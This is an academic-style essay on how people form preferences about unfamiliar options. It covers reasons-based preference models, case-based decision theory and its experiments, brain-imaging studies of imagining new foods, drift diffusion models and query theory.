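An agent can derive the wrong preference because of how she describes the options. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Quantified preference logic*, imagine someone who could have dinner with Barack Obama alone or with both Obama and Mitt Romney. She wants lively conversation and a chance to influence policy. Dinner with both would be livelier but give her less influence, so she may prefer to dine with Obama alone. If she gave each guest a positive weight and added the weights, she would wrongly conclude that she wanted both. She could instead score each dinner on conversation and influence and add up those scores. But she would first have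 to realise that a second guest would reduce her influence, which she can't work out from her ratings of each guest separately.

New options can also reveal a conflict in a weighing relation that caused no trouble before. In another example from Dietrich and List, a buyer knows of three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green, and the Hybrid is big and green.

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cars | What follows |
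|---|---|---|
| fast, big | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid | {fast} > {big} |
| big, green | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle | {big} > {green} |
| fast, green | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer | {green} > {fast} |

Each of her rankings is transitive, but the weighing relation behind them is circular. When she considers all three properties, she is indifferent between the cars, and the circularity doesn't matter because every car has two of the properties. Now suppose a dealer offers her a Ferrari that is only fast, an old van that is only big, and a small car that is only green. If she considers all three properties, she prefers the Ferrari to the van, the van to the small car, and the small car to the Ferrari. To rank them transitively, she has to change at least one of these preferences. Dietrich and List prove that the weighing relation must be transitive if the alternatives include one for every possible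 combination of properties, so a buyer who had faced all these cars from the start could not have had a circular one.

### Predicting choices in new situations

An observer who has worked out which properties are salient to someone, and what her weighing relation is, can try to predict what she will choose from a new menu. Dietrich and List compare three ways of doing this, which differ in how much the new situation must resemble an old one.

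In one example, Bonnie always takes the largest fruit in the basket. A cautious onlooker predicts her choice only if the new basket matches an old one in every property on the onlooker's list, including those Bonnie ignores. A semi-courageous onlooker disregards the properties of the fruit that Bonnie ignores, and so can still predict her choice if the largest fruit is now a pear instead of an apple. But the situation must still have the same features as one the onlooker has seen. A courageous onlooker also disregards features of the situation that have never affected which properties Bonnie considers.

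The courageous method can make wrong predictions. Another character, William, politely avoids taking the last fruit of any kind, unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit. The smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners and take the largest fruit. If an onlooker has seen him choose only from baskets without chocolate, the courageous method predicts that he will stay polite when chocolate appears. The semi-courageous method makes no prediction, because the presence of chocolate is a new feature. William's weighing relation already covers every piece of fruit in front of him, but the onlooker cannot know that the new situation changes which properties he considers.

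All three methods require the options, as the person sees them, to match a set she has faced before. Dietrich and List note that an observer could drop this requirement and predict a choice whenever the weighing relation ranks one of the available combinations highest. The agent with the cakes could then choose from a set of options she had never seen together.

### What makes a property salient

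The model takes the set of salient properties as given. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain how a property becomes salient, but they sketch three possibilities. A property might become salient as soon as the agent can tell the options that have it from those that don't. It might become salient only once she understands what it is like. For example, a policy maker may know that a policy will lead to war but not be moved by this because she has no real sense of what war involves. Or a property might become salient when the agent pays attention to it.

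These accounts differ on when the smoky cake leaves her with a gap. If being able to tell smoky cakes from others is enough, she has a gap as soon as she reads the label. If she has to understand what smokiness is like in a cake, she may rank it as an ordinary sweet cake and have no gap until she takes a bite. If the gap depends on attention, a waiter could create it by mentioning the smoke.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the model doesn't determine which properties a person is considering. He imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a theorist could list the colour of the cup as the only property salient to her and still get her preference right, even though the colour isn't one of her reasons.

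The two explanations can predict different choices when the situation changes. If the café serves the tea in the red cup, a theorist who relied on colour will predict that she takes the tea. Dietrich and List would also allow evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. But an onlooker who has seen only one familiar choice and has no other evidence can't tell a property that matters to her from one that happens to accompany it.

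Schwarz considers defining a salient property as one that is a reason for the person's preference. A theorist who did this could no longer use the model to explain what reasons are, and the definition would still leave out many reasons. Rain, for example, is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but the person carrying it values being warm and dry, not the rain itself. The rain is evidence that the umbrella will help. Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List cover reasons that concern what ultimately matters to a person, but not reasons for thinking that an option will provide it.

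This objection doesn't refute the method of derivation, which Schwarz otherwise accepts as a flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory. But it shows that the method requires the agent to know which properties each option has. A patient choosing between two new drugs may know exactly how she would weigh pain relief against drowsiness, but not know which of the drugs will make her drowsy.

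### Could the model explain anything?

Dietrich and List reply that even one modest assumption makes their model testable, although theorists can choose both the salient properties and the weighing relation and so might seem able to account for any behaviour. If a person never considers more than three properties at a time, she can distinguish at most eight combinations (2³), so her ranking can have at most eight levels. Someone who strictly ranked nine cakes on one occasion would refute that version of the model. Separability is testable too. If a person prefers one cake to another, she should still prefer it when both come with cream, as long as she considers the same properties throughout.

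Dietrich and List concede that the model can explain anything if theorists may use any property they like. A theorist could invent a property such as "being this apple in this basket" for every option in every situation, and rank these properties to match whatever the person chose. But standard choice theory has the same weakness. If an apple from one basket and the same apple from another count as different options, no two choices can contradict each other. In both theories, someone has to decide in advance which distinctions are allowed.

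Such made-up properties are useless for predicting preferences in new situations. A property helps with a new option only if earlier options had it too, and nobody has yet ranked an option with the property "being this apple in tomorrow's basket". A theorist who relies on such properties can explain every past choice but can't predict any new ones.

### New properties or new information?

In standard decision theory, by contrast, an agent has fixed preferences over fully described outcomes, and changes her mind about an option only when she learns more about where it will lead. On this view, someone who has never tried tea jelly already ranks every taste it could turn out to have, and lacks only information about which one it has. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will love it, with a utility of 10, and a 70 per cent chance that she will find it unpleasant, with a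 utility of 2. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so if ice cream has a utility of 6, she prefers ice cream.

This account fits many cases well, including the umbrella and the two drugs. It may also fit the gallstones case, if the patient has only learned that rich food will hurt. Dietrich and List accept that information explains some changes in preference but argue that it cannot explain all of them. One reason is that the agent would need to have given some probability to every relevant outcome beforehand, so she could never come across one she had not thought of.

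They also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar. He expects that once he is inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient and he will want to drink. If only new information could change his preference, he would have no reason to guard against the change, since he would be better informed afterwards. People can also switch back and forth, wanting wine whenever they are in a bar and regretting it whenever they leave. Learning doesn't normally cause such repeated switching, because it rules out possibilities for good.

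A defender of fixed preferences could answer that wine in a bar and wine at home are different outcomes, and that the man has always ranked them differently. This works, but if 20 yes-or-no features of a situation might matter, every drink becomes more than a million separate outcomes, and the man must have a preference between any two of them. Dietrich and List find this psychologically implausible.

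Dietrich and List prefer to keep preferences fixed another way, by treating the weighing relation itself as a fixed preference between options as the agent perceives them. Someone who thinks a caffè latte and a flat white are the same drink is indifferent between them, and may come to prefer one after noticing a difference. This version gives the same predictions as the original model, and Dietrich and List suggest that psychologists may have to decide which describes people better.

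The disagreement with the information account matters more for new options. If the agent lacks only information about the smoky cake, she should be able to say whether she prefers it to the healthy one once she has tasted it and knows what is in it. But if her weighing relation doesn't yet cover smoky cakes, she could know all this and still have no preference.

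## Judging a new option by similar past cases

Someone whose ranking of properties doesn't cover smoky cakes could still ask how similar things turned out when she tried them. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1748 that "from causes which appear similar we expect similar effects." The decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) built case-based decision theory, a formal theory of choice, on this idea.

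Gilboa and Schmeidler meant case-based decision theory for problems that standard decision theory handles awkwardly. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, they describe a couple who need a nanny. To calculate expected utilities, the couple would have to list every way each candidate might perform, including ways that haven't occurred to them, and give each a probability. Instead they ask for references. They learn from each reference how the candidate did with another family, and they give more weight to families like their own.

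### The formula

A case consists of a problem *q* that somebody faced, the act *a* they chose and the result *r*. The agent's memory *M* is the set of cases she knows about, which can include other people's. A similarity function *s* gives each pair of problems a number from 0 to 1, and a utility function *u* measures how good each result was. When she faces a new problem *p*, she scores each act by adding up its past results, weighted by similarity:

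*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) *u*(*r*), summed over the cases (*q*, *a*, *r*) in *M*

She then chooses the act with the highest score. She uses all the cases she remembers, including those that turned out badly, whereas an agent who repeats a past choice whenever the situation is familiar enough relies on one precedent. For example, when American politicians debated sending troops to Bosnia in the 1990s, supporters cited the Gulf War and opponents cited Vietnam. The formula counts both wars and weights each by its similarity to Bosnia.

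Similarity here also depends on whether a past case comes to mind. If a voter doesn't think of the Korean War when considering Bosnia, its similarity for him is zero, even if he would agree that the two are alike.

The agent never has to imagine what would have happened if she had acted differently, but relying only on actual past cases can be too strict. Suppose Jane takes road A to the airport and hears on the way that road B is closed for long-term construction. Next week she will surely avoid road B, although she has never had a bad trip on it. Gilboa and Schmeidler handle this by adding to her memory a hypothetical case in which she took road B and arrived late.

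### The aspiration level

Unlike in most decision theories, adding the same amount to every utility can change the choice here, because results above zero count in favour of an act and results below zero count against it. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret zero as the agent's aspiration level, the result that would just satisfy her.

Suppose an agent has chosen one act ten times, with a payoff of 1 each time, and another act twice, with a payoff of 4 each time. All these cases are fully similar to the present one. If her aspiration level is 0, the acts score 10 and 8, so she chooses the first again, even though its payoff was lower each time. If her aspiration level is 2, she subtracts 2 from every payoff, so the scores become −10 and 4 and she chooses the second.

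The aspiration level also determines when she tries something new. A newcomer to a town has no memories of its bakeries, so they all score zero and she picks one at random. If the bread falls below her aspiration level, that bakery's score becomes negative and she tries another. Once she finds a bakery that exceeds that level, she keeps going there, even if a better one is next door. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing.

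She can escape this trap if her aspirations change with experience. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) study an agent who faces the same problem repeatedly and moves her aspiration level towards the best average result so far. If she also occasionally raises it above that average, she will almost always end up choosing an act with the highest expected utility. This theorem doesn't apply to someone who has to choose a medical treatment only once.

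### Options she has never tried

The original formula handles new options poorly because it gives any untried act a score of zero, as there are no past cases of it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, point out the odd consequences. A house buyer would be as likely to buy in a neighbourhood she doesn't know as in one where she used to live. A shopper would judge a new product without considering the company's other products.

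They therefore let acts resemble one another too. The similarity function now compares pairs, each made up of a problem and an act:

*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*((*p*, *a*), (*q*, *b*)) *u*(*r*), summed over all cases (*q*, *b*, *r*) in *M*

Comparing pairs of problems and acts is useful because the right act often depends on the problem. For example, driving on the left in New York means driving on the wrong side of the road, so it is more like driving on the right in London than like driving on the left there.

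Another version also compares the possible results of an option with past results. For example, someone who has bought drinks from vending machines expects a sandwich machine to deliver a sandwich when he presses the button, although he has never seen a machine do so. He can predict from past cases what he will get, but he has to know already how much he would like it.

None of these formulas leaves a preference gap, because any two scores can be compared. If two foods resemble nothing the agent remembers, both score zero, and under the theory she is indifferent between them. But she may have no view about either, which is a preference gap rather than indifference.

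### Adding or averaging

Suppose a diner is choosing between a pumpkin curry she has never tried and a mushroom risotto she has had once. She rated the risotto 4, and its similarity to itself is 1, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. The curry resembles three other dishes she remembers, none of which resembles the risotto.

| Past dish | Similarity to the curry | Result | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|
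| lentil curry | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| pumpkin soup | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| mango sorbet | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

The curry's sum is 4.8, so the diner orders the curry under this formula. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a rule that divides the sum by the total similarity, which gives a weighted average. The curry's similarities add up to 1.4, so its average is about 3.4, and the diner orders the risotto under this rule.

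Adding results counts every satisfying case as a further reason to choose an option. If the diner had eaten the risotto twice, with a result of 4 both times, its sum would be 8 and she would order it again, although she learned nothing new about its quality from the second plate. Adding can therefore turn a choice into a habit. The ranking also depends on her aspiration level. With only one plate of risotto, raising that level by 2 gives the curry and the risotto a score of 2 each, and raising it further makes her prefer the risotto.

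Averaging treats past cases as evidence of how good one more plate would be, so a second identical plate doesn't change the average. Raising the aspiration level lowers both averages equally without changing their order. But the average doesn't reflect how weak the evidence is. If the diner remembered only the sorbet, the curry's average would be 10, and it would still be 10 if the similarity were 0.001 instead of 0.1. At a similarity of exactly zero, it would drop to 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler find averaging more plausible when very similar problems keep recurring, and less so when someone remembers only remotely related cases, as people facing something new often do.

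### Experiments

Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, asked students to act as monopolists in 30 unrelated markets and choose one of four production levels in each. For each market, students saw four past scenarios, one per production level, with the profit earned and five market conditions such as wind and humidity. Coloured shapes represented the values of these conditions, so students could see whether two values matched but not how far apart they were. The researchers measured a past scenario's similarity as the share of its conditions that matched the current market.

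In one market, producing 100 units had earned 3,880 in a scenario that matched on three of five conditions, and producing 150 had earned 5,580 in a scenario that matched on only one. Multiplying each profit by the share of conditions matched gives 2,328 for 100 units and 1,116 for 150. The other two production levels score 1,428 and 848. Case-based decision theory therefore predicts that participants will produce 100, whereas someone who chose the level with the highest past profit would produce 150.

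The table gives the number of participants for whom each rule predicted more than 7, 15 or 20 of the 30 choices. Random guessing would get 7.5 right on average.

| When participants learned their profits | Rule | More than 7 | More than 15 | More than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the end (33 people) | case-based | 32 | 13 | 6 |
| at the end (33 people) | highest past profit | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| after each choice (39 people) | case-based | 31 | 10 | 6 |
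| after each choice (39 people) | highest past profit | 34 | 8 | 4 |

The case-based rule predicted choices clearly better than the simpler rule when participants learned their profits only at the end, and about equally well when they learned them immediately. Grosskopf and colleagues suggest that immediate feedback changed how people decided. Even when feedback came only at the end, the case-based rule predicted no more than half of the choices for 20 of the 33 participants.

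The experiment also bears on whether people add or average. Each production level appeared only once in the history, so its average was its past profit, provided at least one condition matched. Averaging would usually lead people to copy the level with the highest past profit, and with delayed feedback that rule did worse. But participants may have used a simpler rule than weighting profits by similarity. Grosskopf and colleagues note that choosing the level from the most similar scenario, as long as it had made a profit, gives the same prediction in all but three markets.

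Their test assumes a particular measure of similarity. *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) avoids this assumption. The researchers asked 53 students in Rotterdam to choose between bets on next month's price of a house in South Holland and of an apartment in North Brabant. The students saw how much prices had risen for other kinds of home in other provinces. The researchers varied one of these figures until a student was indifferent between the bets. One student, told that houses in North Holland had gone up by 15.9 per cent a year, was indifferent when the figure for houses in Limburg was 19.8 per cent. By comparing how much different figures had to change, the researchers could work out how much weight each case had.

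If people add up cases, the relative weights of two cases shouldn't depend on which others they know about. This prediction held in one comparison but failed in another. Students gave Limburg houses less weight in judging the North Brabant apartment when they also saw a figure for apartments in Utrecht. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that a house seemed less relevant once students could compare with an apartment. In a second experiment, 23 students saw cases that were easier to compare, and none of the theory's predictions failed.

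Other researchers have tested the theory on repeated choices. Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann (2013), in *Experimental evidence on case-based decision theory*, compared it with reinforcement learning and with classical rules for choosing under uncertainty. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that it fitted that study's data better than some of its rivals. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, found that it could reproduce how overall levels of cooperation changed in an earlier experiment. However, people soon gain direct experience of their options in repeated problems, so these results are less informative about new options.

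People seem to reason differently when they can work out the probabilities. In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*, Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019) showed participants past results from two lotteries and asked how much one lottery was worth. In one treatment the lotteries were negatively correlated, so a win on one made a win on the other less likely. A case-based reasoner would ignore the other lottery's wins or, if the lotteries seemed similar, treat those wins as a reason to value this one more. The researchers found no evidence that participants neglected correlation in this way, although valuations in that treatment didn't fit standard probabilistic reasoning either.

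### Trying new restaurants

*Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (Schulz, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of an online food delivery service. It found signs that when customers explored new options, they generalized from what they had learned. This fits the idea that people judge a new restaurant by similar ones. It also fits the idea that people derive preferences from an option's properties, since a customer who likes spicy food might pick a new Thai restaurant without thinking of any particular meal.

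Schulz and colleagues also found that customers tried to reduce their uncertainty about restaurants. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's formulas, by contrast, an agent may try something new because her usual choices disappoint her or because it resembles something she liked, but knowing little about an option never makes it more attractive to her.

### Which similarities count

To use any of these formulas, an agent has to judge how similar two cases are, and to do that she seems to need to know already which features matter. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of Mary, who has had a good experience with a green car of make 1 and a bad one with a blue car of make 2. She now has to choose between a green car of make 2 and a blue car of make 1. Each shares one feature with the good car and one with the bad car. If Mary is three years old, she may go by colour and choose the green car. If she is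 thirty, she will probably go by make and choose the blue one. Her memories are the same at either age, so they don't determine her preference until she has a way of comparing cars.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, essentially only one similarity function fits them, so it can be inferred from those preferences. One condition is that she can rank all the available acts for every possible history of results. Mary therefore couldn't use this method to form a preference she doesn't yet have, though an observer could use it to describe how she compares cars.

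A better reply is that people learn from experience which similarities matter. Suppose Mary has also owned red and white cars of makes 3 and 4. The table shows three possible histories, with the result for each car. The third is the sum of the other two.

| Past car | History A | History B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, make 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red, make 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| white, make 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
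| white, make 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| green, make 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| blue, make 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In history A, both cars of make 3 were good and both cars of make 4 were bad, whatever their colour. Mary learns to go by make, so she chooses the blue car of make 1 because it has the same make as a good car. In history B, the red cars were good and the white ones bad, so she learns to go by colour. She chooses the same blue car because the other blue car was good. In the combined history, colour and make predict quality equally well, and the green and blue cars she has owned were both neutral, so she has no reason to prefer either of the new cars.

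An agent with a fixed similarity function could not have these preferences. The blue car's lead over the green one in the combined history would be the sum of its leads in A and B, so she would still prefer the blue car. If Mary learns what to compare, she can learn something from several cases together that she could not learn from any one of them alone, so she can no longer evaluate an option by adding up each case's separate contribution. The Utrecht apartments may have affected the students in Rotterdam in this way. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that their formulas leave out this second level of learning, and they call it a challenge to find a model that includes it.

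Learning also doesn't remove the need for prior judgements of similarity. In another of their examples, John wants to order concert tickets in the afternoon. He once phoned a ballet theatre in the afternoon and got through quickly, and he once used the concert hall's website at night without trouble. From ordering cinema tickets he has learned that the time of day matters more than the venue, so he phones. But this lesson helps him only if the features that matter for cinemas also matter for concert halls, which he can't learn from ordering cinema tickets. Likewise, a diner who has never eaten a smoky cake can't learn from past cakes how much smokiness matters. She could rely on her experience of smoked fish, but only if she already thinks that her taste in fish is a good guide to her taste in cake.

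## Imagining a new option from remembered parts

Someone who has drunk tea and eaten jelly, but never tried tea jelly, can imagine eating it. She recalls the taste of tea and the texture of jelly, combines them, and notices whether the result appeals to her. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formulas score each past meal separately, whereas a person imagining tea jelly combines her memories before she evaluates anything.

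### Brain scans of people imagining new foods

*Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory* (Shadlen and Shohamy, 2016) includes tea jelly among its examples of choices that depend on combining memories. The example comes from an experiment that Barron, Dolan and Behrens published in 2013. They paired familiar foods to make 13 new ones, including pea mousse, beetroot custard, onion mints, and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. One group of 19 people saw the foods but could not taste or smell them. Another 20 people tasted each food once, though the researchers excluded one person for doing poorly on the tasks.

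Participants then lay in a scanner and chose between pairs of the new foods, knowing they would have to eat one of their choices afterwards. As they chose, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose and fell with how much they valued the food they picked. So people could put a value on foods they had never tasted. To find out how, the researchers used a second task.

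The experimenters picked two new foods for each participant, made from four ingredients that the participant liked and had just tasted. Participants learned to associate each new food and each ingredient with abstract pink shapes. In the scanner, they saw one shape at a time and vividly imagined the food it stood for. The experimenters occasionally asked a question, such as whether the food was salty, to check that participants were doing so. They used shapes instead of photographs because a photograph of tea jelly looks like jelly, and that resemblance alone could have affected the scans.

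A scanner cannot pick out single neurons, so the researchers relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less to something when it is repeated. If people imagine tea jelly using some of the same neurons that represent tea, then tea jelly should produce a weaker response just after tea than just after avocado. If they represent tea jelly as a single thing, the response should be the same after either one.

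In the first of three blocks, people who had never tasted the new foods showed a weaker response to tea jelly after tea in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. The researchers also reasoned that repeatedly thinking of tea and jelly together would link the two memories, so that jelly alone would produce a weaker response after tea. They found this in the medial prefrontal cortex, but not at first in the hippocampus.

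The link between ingredients was stronger in people who later bid more for the new foods in an auction. The correlation was 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus, after the researchers controlled for how much people valued the ingredients. This suggests that the two memories were active together while people evaluated the combination. But the correlations come from only 18 people, so the measured 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8.

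### From imagining to remembering

In the second and third blocks, the response to tea jelly depended less on whether tea had come just before it. Participants became faster and more accurate at the imagining task over the same period, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that people who have imagined tea jelly often enough have a memory of tea jelly itself and no longer need to build it from its parts. They would then retrieve its value from memory instead of deriving it, even though they hadn't tasted it.

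A single real taste seemed to do the same. The group that had tasted the foods showed less sign of combining ingredients, though some of the differences between the groups were weak. The table gives the probability of a difference at least this large, in the predicted direction, if tasting had no effect.

| Effect that was smaller after tasting | Region | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| weaker response to a new food after its ingredient | hippocampus | below 0.01 |
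| weaker response to a new food after its ingredient | medial prefrontal cortex | 0.053 |
| weaker response to an ingredient after its partner | medial prefrontal cortex | 0.033 |

Researchers usually treat a probability below 0.05 as significant. These tests counted only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would double the probabilities, leaving only the hippocampal result significant. The groups did differ significantly in both regions in broader tests that covered both effects at once.

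The comparison between groups is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that the name alone caused the effect. Because the name "tea jelly" contains the word "tea", people might think of tea whenever they think of tea jelly, without using their memory of tea to judge how the jelly would taste. But the people who had tasted the foods had learned the same names and shapes, so if the name were enough, they should have shown the effect just as strongly.

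The experiment does not show how people combine the parts. Two people with the same memories of tea and jelly might imagine different desserts, and the scans would look much the same whether each had worked out what her memories implied or made up a blend that those memories did not determine.

### Adding up evidence until there is enough

Even someone who can imagine tea jelly may hesitate between it and rice pudding. Shadlen and Shohamy explain this kind of hesitation with a model that researchers developed largely to study perception. In a typical experiment, a person or monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and decides whether it is drifting left or right. In the model, each moment provides a little unreliable evidence. The viewer keeps a running total and answers when the total reaches a threshold, which takes longer when the drift is hard to see.

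Choices between snacks follow the same pattern. People take longer and choose less consistently when they value two snacks about equally. This is puzzling because a picture of two snacks shows everything at once, so looking longer provides no new evidence. Shadlen and Shohamy propose that the evidence comes from memory. A person might recall how filling one snack is or the last time she ate the other, or use such memories to imagine eating each one now. In their account, each memory shifts the accumulated evidence towards one of the snacks.

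If *E*ₜ is the total after *t* memories and *e*ₜ is how strongly the latest one favours the first option over the second, then

*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ, starting from *E*₀ = 0

She chooses the first option if the total reaches a threshold *A*, and the second if it reaches −*A*. Suppose the options are tea jelly and rice pudding, her threshold is 3, and positive numbers count towards tea jelly.

| What she recalls | *e*ₜ | Total |
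|---|---|---|
| iced tea on a hot day | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| jelly at a birthday party | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| a bitter cup of tea that had gone cold | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| a heavy rice pudding last week | +1.2 | 1.5 |
| a sharp, refreshing lemon jelly | +1.7 | 3.2 |

The fifth memory takes the total past 3, so she orders tea jelly. If she were in a hurry and had a threshold of 1.5, she would order it after the second memory. But if she had remembered the bitter tea first, she would have ordered rice pudding immediately with the lower threshold, and still ordered tea jelly with a threshold of 3. So the order of her memories matters more when she stops early.

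The standard mathematical version, called the drift diffusion model, treats evidence as a continuous stream with an average strength μ and random variation around it. If the variance is 1 per unit of time, the probability that she chooses the option her evidence favours on average, and the average time she takes, are

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μ*A*)) and *T* = (*A*/μ) tanh(μ*A*)

With a threshold of 2 and strong evidence (μ = 1), she picks the favoured option 98 per cent of the time and takes 1.9 units of time on average. With weak evidence (μ = 0.2), she picks it only 69 per cent of the time and takes twice as long. If she halved her threshold, she would decide in about 1 unit but pick it only 60 per cent of the time.

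If her memories favour neither option on average, μ is zero. She still chooses eventually, because random variation moves the total to one threshold or the other. Someone with a preference gap could therefore think for a while, choose tea jelly and feel that she had found a reason, even though she would have ordered rice pudding on a day when other memories came to mind first.

In another version of the model, each option has its own total, and the first option to reach the threshold is chosen. Shadlen and Shohamy think this may suit choices between foods better, since a memory of tea provides little evidence about rice pudding, whereas evidence that dots are moving left is always evidence that they are not moving right. This version also extends easily to a menu with three or more desserts.

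It is less obvious why people would consult memories one at a time, since the brain does so much in parallel. Shadlen and Shohamy suggest that many brain areas can supply evidence, but it has to pass through a narrow channel to reach the neurons that add it up. They call this mechanism speculative, and they accept that people make many decisions from habit or from a single piece of evidence.

### Do people consult memory even about familiar snacks?

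An experiment by Gluth and others, which Shadlen and Shohamy describe, gives the model some support. Participants learned where different snacks belonged on a screen and then chose between two locations, so they had to remember which snack went with each. They had practised some locations twice as often as others. Their choices and response times fitted the model, and both depended on how strong the memories were. The review *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* adds that people tend to favour options they remember more vividly. If this bias extends to imagined foods, a new dessert may gain an advantage because its ingredients are easy to recall.

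In those experiments, people could not choose sensibly without using memory. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) asked whether memory also matters when people choose between two familiar snacks in plain view. They scanned 30 people who had already said how much they would pay for each snack. For comparison, the same people judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow.

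People took longer over both tasks when the options were harder to tell apart. But activity in the hippocampus increased with decision time more for snacks than for dots. This effect appeared in parts of the hippocampus that were also active when the participants recognised objects they had seen two days earlier. It remained when the researchers controlled for how close the two options were, so the difficulty of the choice alone did not explain it.

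Scans can show that the hippocampus is active during a choice, but not that people need it to choose. So the researchers also tested six people with amnesia, who had damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, and 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal ability. The patients judged the dots about as quickly and accurately as the healthy group. But they took almost twice as long to choose between snacks, and their choices were less consistent with the values they had given earlier.

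The extra time is surprising, since we might expect people with fewer memories to consult to decide faster. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the patients kept searching for evidence they could not find. They also tested whether people choose quickly when they love or hate one of the snacks, and otherwise choose slowly and roughly at random. This rule fitted the healthy participants' data worse than the drift diffusion model did, but the patients' response times showed some signs of this pattern.

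*Remembering to choose the future* (Fellows, 2019), a commentary on this study, concludes that people need the hippocampus to assess options before they choose by value. But the patients still tended to pick the snack they had valued more highly, so they must have had some other way of judging snacks, perhaps a rough sense of how good each one was. Six patients are also too few to show how much such patients differ from one another. The review *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes a second study with a similar result, in which people with hippocampal damage had trouble choosing between familiar foods but compared numbers as well as healthy people did.

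Both patient studies used familiar foods, so neither repeats the tea jelly experiment. Someone who can no longer recall particular meals may still know roughly how much she likes crisps, but she has no similar impression of tea jelly. If imagining new foods depends on the hippocampus, the patients should have even more trouble with new foods than with familiar ones.

### Values that move as people choose

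If people work out values as they choose, those values may change from one choice to the next. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, looked for such changes in the choices of the same 30 people. Participants chose the snack they had rated higher only 64 per cent of the time. For all but four of them, the person's other choices predicted a given choice better than the ratings did.

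The researchers then tried a simple rule that raises a snack's value each time someone chooses it and lowers the rejected snack's value by the same amount. On a rating scale of $0 to $3, an adjustment of about 18 cents fitted best on average. If someone values one snack at $2.00 and another at $1.90 and picks the first, the rule changes the values to $2.18 and $1.72, which widens the difference from 10 cents to 46. The revised values also predicted how long people took to choose, although the researchers had not used response times to calculate them.

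This does not prove that the values changed. If the first ratings were careless, each choice would give the researchers better information about a fixed value. Snack pairs that appeared twice provide stronger evidence, because people were more likely to repeat their choice if the two occasions were close together. With fixed values and unrelated random errors, the delay should make no difference. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that a person's state of mind lasts for several choices. Seeing chips may make her notice that she wants something salty, and saltiness then counts for more in that choice and the next few. She may also repeat a choice because she remembers it, which is less likely after a longer delay.

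### The order in which considerations come to mind

In the tea jelly example, changing the order of the memories changed the choice only when the diner stopped early. Query theory, which the psychologists Elke Weber and Eric Johnson helped to develop, gives order a larger role. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, they propose that people form a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, often without noticing. People usually search for all the points in favour of an option before looking for points against it, or the other way round. The answers to the first question make it harder to recall answers to the second, much as hearing your old phone number can make you forget the new one for a moment.

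Suppose someone's memory holds five points in favour of tea jelly and five against. If she recalls all five on the side she searches first but only three on the other, then whether she recalls more points for or against depends on where she starts. The hurried diner could have corrected for the bitter cup of tea by thinking longer, but that may not help here, because searching one side first has temporarily blocked some of the memories on the other side.

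The task often determines which reasons people think of first. In Weber and Johnson's account, someone selling her house thinks first of its attractions, while a buyer may start with its faults. Likewise, someone asked to choose one of three CDs looks for reasons to want each, while someone asked to reject one looks for reasons against each. A diner may therefore be more likely to end up with tea jelly if the waiter asks which dessert she wants than if he asks which one to leave out of a set menu.

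In the 1980s, Stephen Hoch tested the effect of order by asking people for reasons they would buy a product in the future and reasons they would not. Some people began with the reasons for buying and others with the reasons against. People gave more reasons in answer to the first question. Those who began with the reasons for buying were also more likely to predict they would buy the product.

When Hoch had participants wait between listing the reasons and making the prediction, the second list influenced the prediction more than the first did. Weber and Johnson take this as support for their explanation, because this kind of memory blocking is usually brief. Since the effect depends on timing, an observer who knows only which question came first cannot tell which way the preference will shift.

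Cues in the surroundings can also affect which memories come to mind. Mandel and Johnson gave an online furniture shop an opening page with clouds and blue sky in the background, which made visitors think of comfort. These visitors were more likely than others to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. If someone has never compared two couches before, such a cue may determine which one she comes to prefer.

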